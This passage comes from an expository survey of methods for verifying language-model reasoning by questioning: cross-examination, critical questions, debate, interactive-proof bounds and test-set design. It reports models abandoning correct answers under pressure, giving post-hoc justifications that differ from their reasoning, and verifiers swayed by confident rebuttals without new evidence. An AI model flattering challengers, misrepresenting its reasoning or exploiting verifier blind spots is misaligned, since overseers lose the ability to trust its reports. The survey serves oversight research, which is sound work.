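The companion argument that *n*² + *n* is always even rests on the same three cases, but its conclusion is true. When the verifier again asks why the pattern should continue, the respondent can say that *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1), and that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. That is a complete proof, but it was not in the chain. If the verifier judges the whole conversation, it will accept a flawed chain. The same question led to a correct rejection for *n*² + *n* + 41 because that conclusion was false and no answer could repair the argument.

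Questioning is therefore most vulnerable to repairs when the answer is right, which is also when direct judgement is most likely to miss bad steps. The respondent may make a repair without trying to hide anything, because a valid proof is a better reply to "why?" than an admission that three cases prove nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that developers score what models say about their own processing against a target, such as a right answer, that a model can reach without describing its processing faithfully. In questioning, the target is a reply that satisfies the verifier.

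An experimenter who has a model's original internal reasoning can compare it directly with the explanation the model gives afterwards. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) gives a judge both and asks whether they are consistent. For example, the judge has to look for a model that guesses while reasoning and then presents the answer as carefully derived.

Without such access, the verifier can write down the chain's claims before asking anything, then record whether each reply explains a step, adds to it or replaces it. One test is whether the new reading makes sense of the rest of the text. For example, an author who had the factorisation *n*(*n* + 1) in mind had no need to check *n* = 1, 2 and 3. Another test is to put the same question to several fresh copies of the model. If they give different justifications, the text probably didn't determine any of them. The verifier can also return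 separate verdicts on the original chain and the repaired argument. A user who only wants to know whether *n*² + *n* is even can then still use the proof.

### Looking for contradictions

Early work on questioning dealt with single facts, not chains of reasoning. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed cross-examination from the courts. They reasoned that a false claim is likely to conflict with the same model's other outputs. An examiner model receives a claim and sends a first set of questions, one at a time, to the model that generated it. The examiner can then send follow-up questions based on the answers, for up to five turns, before it classifies the claim as correct or incorrect. In one example, a model generates the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner sends the question "Who is the Greek god of marriage?", the model answers Hymenaeus.

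With GPT-3 in both roles, a single examination accepted between 30% and 35% of false claims across four sets of factual questions, compared with 77% to 82% when the model was simply asked whether it was sure of its claim. The paper's figures imply that questioning also wrongly rejected about 5% of true claims on two of the sets and just under 30% on the other two. GPT-3 is a very old model, so these rates are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

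The value of the follow-up questions is less clear than the paper suggests. The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of false claims the examiner rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct:

| Question set | One examination | Majority of three | Without follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 74.1 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 78.0 | 68.3 |
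| PopQA | 72.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

Cohen and colleagues compare the last column with the middle one and report a large loss without follow-ups, such as a fall from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the middle column also benefits from a vote among three examinations. If the version without follow-ups ran only once, it should be compared with the first column instead. Follow-ups would then add between 0.2 and 3.9 points, and most of their apparent benefit would come from voting.

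To see why examinations failed, the researchers read 96 of them. Among those where the examiner accepted a false claim, about 80% included at least one wrong answer from the respondent. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked for the number of vertices, it repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each. The model was describing a cube, since an octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each. If it went on describing a cube, it would report 12 edges and six faces, and its answers would all be consistent. To catch the error, the examiner would need to know something about octahedra from another source, such as that they have eight faces.

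Cross-examination generally caught more false answers when researchers had asked GPT-3 to produce them than when it made mistakes on its own. On TriviaQA, cross-examination rejected 98.4% of the requested false answers but only 64.6% of the natural errors. The gap was smaller on two other datasets and reversed on LAMA. A model asked for a false answer could often have given the correct one, so experiments that rely on planted errors may overstate how well questioning catches real mistakes.

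### Defending an argument without an answer key

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against, so Henselmans and colleagues measured how well models could defend the answers they gave. They used 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and nine models. The procedure has four phases:

1. The model gives its verdict on the dilemma in its own words. The researchers collect two texts, the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model presents to the reader.
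2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main pattern of argument in each text and adapts the critical questions for that pattern to the details of the dilemma. The patterns and questions come from the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Thirteen patterns common in moral argument form the main list, with about 45 others in reserve.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, separately score the answers.

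The judges score each answer and the defence as a whole on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. An argument's premises should be reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion, and together give sufficient grounds for it. The researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The judges also record whether the model holds a stable position, but this doesn't count towards the main score.

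Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 scored defences. Of these, 400 were unavailable because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and refusals and technical failures removed another 22, leaving 6,778. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and people settled the remaining cases. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because only 18.2% of defences failed, and two judges who flagged that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges also disagreed most about the models whose defences failed most often. They disagreed about 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, but under 5% of any other model's.

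In the results below, the last column shows how much better the model defended its reasoning than its justification, averaged over the criteria for individual answers:

| Model | Average score | Defences with a failure | Advantage of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.025 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.015 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.032 |
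| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.032 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.015 |

All nine models engaged with the questions, and their answers were almost always relevant. When a defence failed, it was usually because the reasons were insufficient. Claude and DeepSeek have the same average score but very different failure rates, so how the models rank depends heavily on the measure.

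All eight models with readable reasoning defended that reasoning better than the justification based on it, even though the justification is more polished. For the eight models combined, the advantage held on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where scores were already close to the maximum. The differences are small, at most about 0.03 on the average for individual answers.

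These results may also be partly an effect of the set-up. To ask about the reasoning, the researchers had to paste it back into the prompt, so the model could see both its reasoning and its justification. When they asked about the justification, the model could see only the justification. Henselmans and colleagues argue that the extra text is not the whole explanation. GLM's reasoning was the longest relative to its justification, yet it had the smallest advantage on whole-defence scores. For Claude, they had only a summary of the reasoning, which was shorter than the justification but still did better. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of pasting the text back, and suggest testing for one by pasting the justification back in the same way.

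A related finding comes from the second phase, before any questions were asked, so this imbalance doesn't affect it. For each model with readable reasoning, the main pattern of argument in the justification differed from the one in the reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of texts in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications. A verifier that questions only the visible justification may therefore be testing an argument that played little part in the reasoning.

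The study is a useful example of how to generate questions, but it tests only part of multi-turn questioning. The judge writes all its questions from the original text and the model answers them together, so no question can follow up a weak answer. A model that defends a bad argument skilfully will also score well, and without an answer key or a separate set of flawed arguments, the scores cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

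### Hedging

Models in the study seldom contradicted themselves under questioning, and only 2.1% of defences received the lowest score for stability. More often, models weakened the claim they were defending. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of the text in defences with poorly supported answers and 0.88% in the others, although the poorly supported defences were not longer.

Hedging makes a verifier's job harder because vague claims are difficult to refute. If the respondent says that cancelling the sixes "can be a valid simplification in some cases", the claim is true, as 16/64 itself shows. But it doesn't justify the answer unless this is one of those cases. The verifier should then ask which cases those are, and how the respondent knows, without working out the answer another way, that 16/64 is one of them.

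Some hedges are correct. A model that overstated its case should narrow its claim when a question exposes the problem, and an ambiguous dilemma may deserve a conditional answer. Henselmans and colleagues' scoring records when a claim is narrowed but does not separate justified narrowing from evasion. This is easier in an experiment where the flaws in the reasoning are already known. If the model retreats from a flawed step, its concession is accurate and the verifier should reject the original chain. But a cautious model may also retreat from a sound step, so a verifier that treats every hedge as a sign of error will reject sound chains too.

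### Checking the answer against the world

A confident respondent causes the opposite problem by persuading the verifier without new evidence. *When AI reviews science* (2026) answered an AI referee's criticisms of scientific papers with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. A verifier with this weakness will accept more chains the longer it questions a respondent that never concedes.

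VeriCUA checks a program's work against evidence from the computer instead of relying on a respondent's answers. After the program has tried to complete a task, a model called the Judge reads the record of the program's actions and the latest screenshots, and writes a list of checks. If the Judge can't settle a check, it sends a second model, the Probe, to inspect the computer. The Probe may open menus and files but has instructions not to complete or repair the task. This guards against a problem similar to a respondent correcting its argument while explaining it.

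Wang and colleagues trained the Judge to decide what to check and when to stop. During training, the reward was highest for a correct verdict reached without the Probe, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the Judge hadn't used the Probe. On 414 attempts at desktop tasks, the Judge's verdict agreed with an automatic test of the outcome 74.09% of the time with no probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds. Most of the gain came from the first round. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the benefit of probing, because the Judge had learned to use the Probe when unsure. A Judge trained to decide without one might do better than 74.09%.

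Good checks were specific. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4, acting as the Judge without special training, asked for a comparison of all the slides, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained Judge asked for a slide with missing notes, and one such slide was enough to show failure. In another task, the Probe had to find out whether a setting called Presenter Console was off. It needed two steps when the check named the menu containing the setting, but without the menu's name it took nine steps and never found the setting.

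On the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 agreed with the automatic test 81.88% of the time, almost as often as the trained Judge. Across three sets of tasks covering desktop, mobile and web, however, it averaged 68.13%, while the trained Judge, a far smaller model, averaged 74.08%. These figures concern the outcomes of computer tasks, not the soundness of arguments, and they don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

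The same approach works for any reasoning step that makes a testable claim. A verifier can run the code, redo the calculation or look up the source. In the 16/64 case, the respondent only has to state the rule for cancelling. The verifier can then apply that rule to 12/24 itself, so the respondent cannot switch methods.

### Respondents who give way

A respondent may also abandon a *sound* step because the verifier challenges it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to "sycophancy". Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured it by giving eight models multiple-choice questions and then challenging each with a different answer from another model. The first answer was right and the challenge wrong in roughly half the cases, and the reverse was true in the rest.

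The opposing answer reached the model in several ways. Some challenges came as the next turn in the conversation, with or without reasoning. In another condition, the model saw the question, its own answer and the opposing answer together in a single prompt, and had to judge which was more accurate. The table averages the results over the eight models. Its last column is a calculation that assumes an equal number of right and wrong first answers:

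| How the opposing answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Chance that an abandoned answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with the model as judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

Flatly asserting a different answer changed models' answers most often but was the least informative test of whether their original answers were right. Models abandoned three quarters of their correct answers in response, so a switch barely changes the odds that the original answer was wrong. It is more informative when a model does not adopt the asserted answer. In those cases, its first answer was right about 77% of the time.

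Most models resisted wrong answers better when comparing two answers side by side than when challenged in a follow-up. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers after a follow-up with full reasoning, but 43.4% in the side-by-side setting. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o-mini gave up *more* right answers in the side-by-side setting. However, the models also corrected fewer of their wrong answers in that setting. A rough *d′* calculated from the averages is 0.64 for side-by-side judging and 0.54 for the follow-up. The settings therefore differed mostly in how readily the models changed their answers, and only a little in how well they told right from wrong.

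Kim and Khashabi recommend restarting the exchange as an evaluation in a new session. For a verifier, this would mean presenting the disputed step and the objection side by side, without revealing who wrote which. The verifier should also avoid proposing an answer in its question, as in "Surely this step is wrong?", which pressures the respondent. It could ask "What is 12/24 after this step?" instead. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 and 2025, and the conversation and single prompt it compares differ in more than one way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) keeps the pressure the same by giving models an identical message either with the original question or in a second turn, when they can already see the chain they wrote.

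A model being questioned may concede even when its reasoning still supports its first answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models eight times in a row without giving them any new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B had correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue occurs. When asked "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that C was right, but then answered D.

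On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B abandoned 12.0% of its right answers at some point when it could reason first, and 30.1% when it could not. When it abandoned a right answer after reasoning, its reasoning still supported that answer at that moment in 50.7% of cases, compared with 12.8% without the separate reasoning. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, read 100 traces labelled as right despite a wrong reply and agreed with the label in 86. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern, but it seldom abandoned a right answer, so there were very few cases.

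A verifier that sees only the replies would count such a concession as evidence against a sound chain. One that can also read the reasoning would detect the mismatch, but should be careful about using it to correct the answer. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite mismatched answers to fit its reasoning, right answers became wrong more often than the reverse, and accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell by 2.6 points. By then the reasoning included both the right option and the one the challenger had suggested, and the model often chose the wrong one for its new answer.

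## When several small checks can beat one large check

Each question gives a verifier another chance to catch a flaw, but also another chance to reject sound reasoning, because the respondent may back down from a correct step or the verifier may misread a good reply. Whether more questions help depends on how large these risks are. A theory in computer science quantifies them, but for claims that are true or false rather than for written reasoning.

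### A strong prover and a limited verifier

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) set two conditions in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. *Completeness* means that an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness*, used here for the procedure rather than a chain of reasoning, means that no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

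Small numbers can illustrate one of their examples. When you divide the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7, the remainder is always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims, correctly, that no square leaves a remainder of 3. The verifier secretly picks a number from 1 to 6, squares it and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the verifier multiplies the square by 3. Either way, it divides the result by 7 and sends the remainder to the prover, which has to say how the coin fell. Multiplying by 3 always turns the remainder into 3, 5 or 6, so a prover that can recognise the remainders of squares never gets this wrong.

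Suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is false because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier now multiplies by 2 on heads, which turns the remainders 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 4 and 1. The prover sees the same three numbers equally often either way, so it can only guess. It passes one round half the time, and *n* rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ. Anyone can list the squares for 7, but there is no known fast method for a very large number whose factors are unknown. The verifier only has to trust its own coin tosses, so it can check the claim without trusting the prover or knowing how it works.

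Language models can act as provers in interactive proofs. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes a task in which the exchange can last 400 rounds. A false claim still passes with probability below 2⁻⁵⁰, and a prover that follows the procedure never fails. These guarantees hold because the verifier is a program that carries out every check exactly.

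### When the verifier makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption that the verifier never makes a mistake. They have in mind a person questioning a language model. One of their examples is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and draws one at random. The model then has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the records. The analysis uses three numbers:

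- *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. If the schedule breaks at least one of 100 requirements, a random draw misses the problem at most 99% of the time, so *q* is 0.99.
- *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the verifier carries out the check correctly. The organiser might misread a time.
- *a* is a lower limit on the chance that an honest respondent answers adequately when the claim is true. The model might cite the wrong entry.

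The review ends in rejection as soon as a check fails, and in acceptance once enough checks have passed.

A false claim fails a check whenever the verifier carries it out correctly and the check exposes the falsehood. The probability of both is at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the probability that the false claim passes is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This allows for the worst case, in which every bungled check passes. For *n* checks, the limits multiply:

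False acceptance ≤ [1 − *c*₁(1 − *q*)] × … × [1 − *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)]

True acceptance ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ

The number *a* appears only in the limit for true claims, because the protection against false ones can't depend on the respondent's honesty. Every factor in both products is at most one, so adding rounds pushes both limits down. That is good for false acceptance and bad for true acceptance. This table uses *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.98 and *a* = 0.99:

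| Checks | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 73.9% |

No number of checks can keep false acceptance at or below 5% and true acceptance at or above 90%. With four checks, false acceptance is still 6.8%, and true acceptance has already fallen to 88.6%.

The rounds don't have to be independent. The chance of passing two checks is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second *given* that the first passed, and each limit has to hold whatever happened before. A good average success rate is therefore not enough, because *c* must also cover a tired verifier facing a confusing answer late in the review.

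The verifier can also stop as soon as it has enough evidence. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each pass, divides the score by that check's limit, so a limit of 0.5 doubles the score. A failure sets the score to zero. If the claim is false, the score cannot rise on average, so it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. A verifier that accepts only at a score of 20 therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if it chooses its questions as it goes.

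### One multiplication or five random checks

Zhang and colleagues apply the limits to matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a language model gives *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. A verifier can do the whole multiplication and compare the result with *C*, or it can use Freivalds' check. This check picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final column with *C* times *t*. If *C* is correct, the two columns always match.

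For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their product has rows (5, 2) and (11, 4), but the model gives the last entry as 5. If *t* is (1, 0), both sides are (5, 11) and the check misses the error. If *t* is (0, 1), one side is (2, 4) and the other is (2, 5). The wrong entry affects the comparison only when the second number in *t* is 1, which happens half the time. When several entries are wrong, their effects can cancel, but the chance of missing the error is still at most one half, so *q* is 1/2.

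The comparison in the paper uses 20-by-20 matrices and gives both designs the same total effort. It assumes that *c* falls as a check's "load" rises, meaning the amount of material the verifier must read and keep in mind. With the expertise and effort chosen for the example, *c* is 0.995 × *e*^(−load/3.40). The loads are assumptions too:

| | One direct multiplication | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|
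| Assumed load | 0.20 | 0.010 to 0.014 each |
| *q* | 0 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.938 | 0.991 to 0.992 each |
| *a* | 1 | 0.99 each |
| False acceptance, at most | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| True acceptance, at least | 0.938 | 0.911 |

Zhang and colleagues call a review "certified" if it meets its targets for both false and true acceptance. With targets of at most 0.05 for false acceptance and at least 0.90 for true acceptance, only the five random checks qualify. Direct multiplication would expose any error if done correctly, but the verifier might make a mistake, so the chance of false acceptance is up to 1 − 0.938 = 0.062, which is above the target. Each random check can let a false product through about half the time, but the chance that all five do so is at most 0.033. Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets, because four would raise the false-acceptance limit to 0.065 and six would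 lower the true-acceptance limit below 0.90.

This advantage depends heavily on the loads assumed for both the direct multiplication and the small checks. If the direct multiplication has a load of 0.10 instead of 0.20, its limits become 0.034 and 0.966. It then meets both targets and has a higher true-acceptance limit than the five checks. The five checks together involve 75% as much arithmetic as the full multiplication, but their combined load is assumed to be only 30% of its original load. If load were proportional to arithmetic, the true-acceptance limit for the five checks would be about 0.89, and neither design would be certified.

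Nobody has measured these quantities for people reviewing a model's work, and small checks are not always easy. Zhang and colleagues report that in Ought's experiments with single steps, judgements of each step varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Whether one failure should end the review

Extra rounds make the verifier more likely to reject true claims, partly because a single failed check leads to rejection. Goldwasser and colleagues note that repeating an interactive proof many times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error. In the matrix example, the verifier could allow one failure by dividing the same effort among eight random checks and accepting if at least seven pass. If the assumptions also held after a failed check, the probability of accepting a false claim would be at most about 0.041 and the probability of accepting a true one at least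 about 0.970, both comfortably within the targets.

A strict rule can still work better when language models check proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) rejects a proof if a model reports an error in any of several checks. This improved verification, while majority voting made almost no difference. The proposed explanation is that a single check usually misses an error, but false alarms are rare because the model usually has to explain an error before pointing to it.

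When false alarms are common, a strict rule rejects more sound chains, as it did when Taşaltı and colleagues required three approvals from Qwen3.6. The best rule therefore depends on how often flawed chains fail a check and how often sound ones do, and an experimenter has to estimate both rates.

### Spot checks on a reasoning chain

A random matrix check is useful because it has at least an even chance of exposing any error in the product. Checking a random requirement from a long list gives much less evidence. With 100 requirements and a *c* of 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the false-acceptance limit down to 5%, and even a perfect schedule would have almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

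For a short reasoning chain, judging every step is better than sampling steps at random. Suppose a verifier judges each step correctly at least 95% of the time and rejects a chain if it rejects any step. A flawed ten-step chain may have only one bad step, so the chance *q* of drawing a sound step is 0.9. The verifier would need 31 random draws to get the false-acceptance limit below 5%, and a sound chain would then be guaranteed to pass only about 20% of the time. Judging every step once would give the same 5% limit and raise that guarantee to about 60%.

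Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain when sampling is enough. They consider a long computation that relies on many answers, such as human judgements or database look-ups, of which the verifier can check only a few. If the result would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong, a false result must involve many wrong answers, and spot checks are likely to find one. But the verifier has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

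A deductive chain usually fails if any step it needs is wrong. Some arguments are more robust, for example when a conclusion rests on 50 separate observations and would still hold without two or three of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a mistake that everybody makes.

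### Why free-form questions lack a known *q*

When a verifier asks "Why should the pattern continue?", nobody knows the chance that a false claim will survive the question. That chance depends on how well the respondent argues, what the verifier knows, and whether the verifier picked the weak point. The verifier has no complete list of possible flaws to sample from, and the chance can't be calculated as it can for matrices. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues take *q* as given and don't show how to obtain it from free-form dialogue.

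An experimenter could measure how often false claims pass, as the same paper does in simulations with pairs of language models. But that rate applies only to the respondents tested, and *q* has to hold for every respondent and every possible conversation. Sedoc and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a false claim survives *T* challenges with probability at most *q*ᵀ. They don't claim this guarantee for their own procedure, because language models make mistakes as verifiers.

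Multiplying an *average* pass rate can greatly underestimate how many false claims pass every question. Suppose 10% of false claims fall in a verifier's blind spot and pass every question, while the other 90% pass each question 20% of the time, independently. On average, 28% of false claims pass a single question. Raising 0.28 to the fifth power suggests that only 0.2% would pass five questions, but the true figure is just over 10%. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the same point about groups of critics with a shared blind spot. Adding more critics of the same kind cannot reduce the error rate below the level set by that blind spot. Reducing it further requires a new source of evidence, such as a tool, a human expert or a formal check.

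### Mixing in random reference checks

A verifier can regain a known limit on how often it accepts false claims by adding questions whose power to detect errors is known. Suppose the respondent claims that striking out the shared digit works for all 360 fractions of the same form as 16/64. The verifier can test this rule on one of them, drawn at random. The rule works for only four, so a correctly executed check will pass it about 1% of the time, however cleverly the respondent defends it. However, the check tests only the rule that the respondent stated, and the original chain of reasoning may have relied on a different one.

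Zhang and colleagues show how to combine such *reference checks* with free-form questions. Before each round, the verifier fixes the probability *λ* of using a reference check. Otherwise it asks whatever the conversation suggests. The respondent sees the question but not how the verifier chose it. Let *ρ* be the lowest chance that a correctly executed reference check catches a false claim. Even if the other questions never catch anything,

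*q* = 1 − *λρ*,

and a false claim passes each round with probability at most 1 − *cλρ*.

Free-form questions increase the number of passes needed, because the formula doesn't count them toward the target. In the matrix check with *c* and *a* both at 0.99, five passes are enough for the 5% target if every round uses a random column, and the true-acceptance limit is 0.90. If only half the rounds use one, the verifier needs 11 passes and the limit falls to 0.80. In the schedule example, drawing a random requirement in only one round out of five raises the number of passes needed from 332 to 1,663.

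In practice, a well-chosen question may catch far more errors than a random one, but the limit can't depend on that. The verifier can also keep the two kinds of question separate and use the free-form ones only for clarification. In the model, these use up rounds but add no evidence and can't cause a rejection.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) examines a related combination, in which a system runs a weak check that takes little compute and decides when to run a strong one. It separately tracks false acceptances, false rejections and how often the system runs the strong check. Keeping both kinds of error low may require running the strong check more often.

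### Small checks without a dialogue

Zhang and colleagues compare several small checks with one particular large check. Their result doesn't show that small checks beat every single-pass method, or that a dialogue beats a static presentation of the same evidence. They say their analysis leaves the question about dialogue open.

In the matrix example, the dialogue does not improve the verdict, because the verifier asks the model for three results and then recomputes all of them exactly. The model's answers can help locate an error, but each round adds a 1% risk that an inadequate answer will lead the verifier to reject a true claim. If the verifier did the five calculations itself, with the same effort and the same *c*, the false-acceptance limit would still be 0.033 and the true-acceptance limit would rise from 0.911 to about 0.958.

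Dialogue is more useful when the verifier can't produce the evidence alone or doesn't know where to look for it. A respondent might supply the missing proof of a step or point to the record that settles a dispute. But an author could also attach this material to the chain in advance, with an index, so that the verifier could look up what it needed instead of asking.

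## Designing a fair comparison

A verifier that questions a respondent reads more text, uses more computation and has more opportunities to reject than one that reads the chain once. Any of these differences could lower its false acceptance rate even if the questions contributed nothing. An experiment has to control for all three to show that the questioning helps.

The closest well-studied case to multi-turn questioning is multi-agent debate. Usually, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers over a few rounds and then vote. Most studies of debate measure the accuracy of final answers rather than of verdicts on reasoning chains, so they can't establish whether questioning works. They do show that a gain can easily come from something other than the exchange.

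### How a gain can vanish

Comparing debate with a single answer from one model favours debate. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, in which one model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested an early debate method on school mathematics. Debate with three debaters did slightly better than self-consistency with three answers, but each debater answered more than once. With an equal number of responses, self-consistency did significantly better. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested several kinds of debate on seven sets of questions, mainly with GPT-3.5, and found no reliable advantage over self-consistency and similar methods.

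The pattern holds for newer models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates with 23 openly available models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine responses, so the control was a majority vote among nine independent answers. The table shows the average percentage of right answers:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
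| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored between 3.3 and 6.6 points higher than one answer on the last three tasks. It had no measurable gain over the vote on any task and scored 2.3 points lower on common-sense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) because the debaters kept rereading each other's answers.

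Debate had earlier appeared 1.8 points worse than voting in the same comparison because some transcripts were too long for the models to process in full. Fixing this eliminated the difference. Questioning also produces long transcripts, so an experimenter should check that the verifier and respondent receive the whole transcript.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead matched the number of tokens available for thinking. With 100 tokens, debate answered 37.0% of questions correctly on average and a single model 29.0%. With 500, debate averaged 38.0% and the single model 39.0%. The smallest budget was too small for useful reasoning, and debate's advantage disappeared once the single model had enough tokens.

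*Think More or Read More?* (2026) explains that debaters use part of their budget to read each other's arguments, while self-consistency uses all of it for reasoning. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons at equal budgets, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The difference was largest at tight budgets and nearly disappeared at a loose one, so a comparison at a single budget could overstate or understate it.

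Some gains remain under a fair comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer to a coding problem or logic puzzle was right. In one format, the judge saw only a defence from the answer's author, and in another it also saw arguments from a critic. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second independent author did not match this gain, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain it.

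The format of the exchange matters too, so a negative result for one format doesn't rule out the others. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, report that a collaborative format beat earlier debate formats at tasks such as detecting errors. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most use a narrow set of designs adopted by convention.

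### Building the test chains

The simplest way to build a test set is to write several chains for each problem. For 16/64, one chain divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4, a second cancels the sixes and gets 1/4, and a third divides the numerator by 16 and the denominator by 8 and gets 1/8. A verifier that only checks the answer would make no errors on a set with just the first and third types, but if the set contains equal numbers of all three, it will accept every sound chain and half the flawed ones.

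To plant an error, the experimenter changes one step of a sound chain and updates the later steps to match, or keeps the conclusion and replaces the reason for it. The edited chain may differ in style from the original, and a verifier could learn to recognise the editing. The same model should therefore rewrite both versions under the same instructions, and someone should check that neither argument has changed. Both versions should have about the same length, number of steps and level of confidence. For some problems, the experimenter can also write clumsy versions to measure the effect of fluency separately.

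Planted errors are easy to locate, but verifiers often catch them more easily than natural ones. The test set should therefore include both kinds, with results reported separately. An expert can make a sound version of a chain with a natural error by correcting the first bad step and any steps that depend on it, and leaving the rest unchanged.

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a set of prediction tasks about models' reasoning that illustrates matching. In one task, the longer a partial chain was, the more likely the model was to be about to stop reasoning, so a method could score well just by measuring length. The researchers balanced the two classes within each 500-token band of length and within each prompt, so that neither length nor prompt predicted the answer. An experimenter can look for less obvious clues by training a simple program to predict the labels from word frequencies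 and testing it on other problems. If it beats chance, the wording may reveal which chains are flawed.

At least two experts should label each chain independently before any verifier runs, deciding whether it is sound and, if not, marking the first step that breaks the argument. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that another person should be able to regenerate the labels from scratch and get roughly the same dataset. Chains the experts disagree on should go in a separate group, since dropping them could remove the hardest cases.

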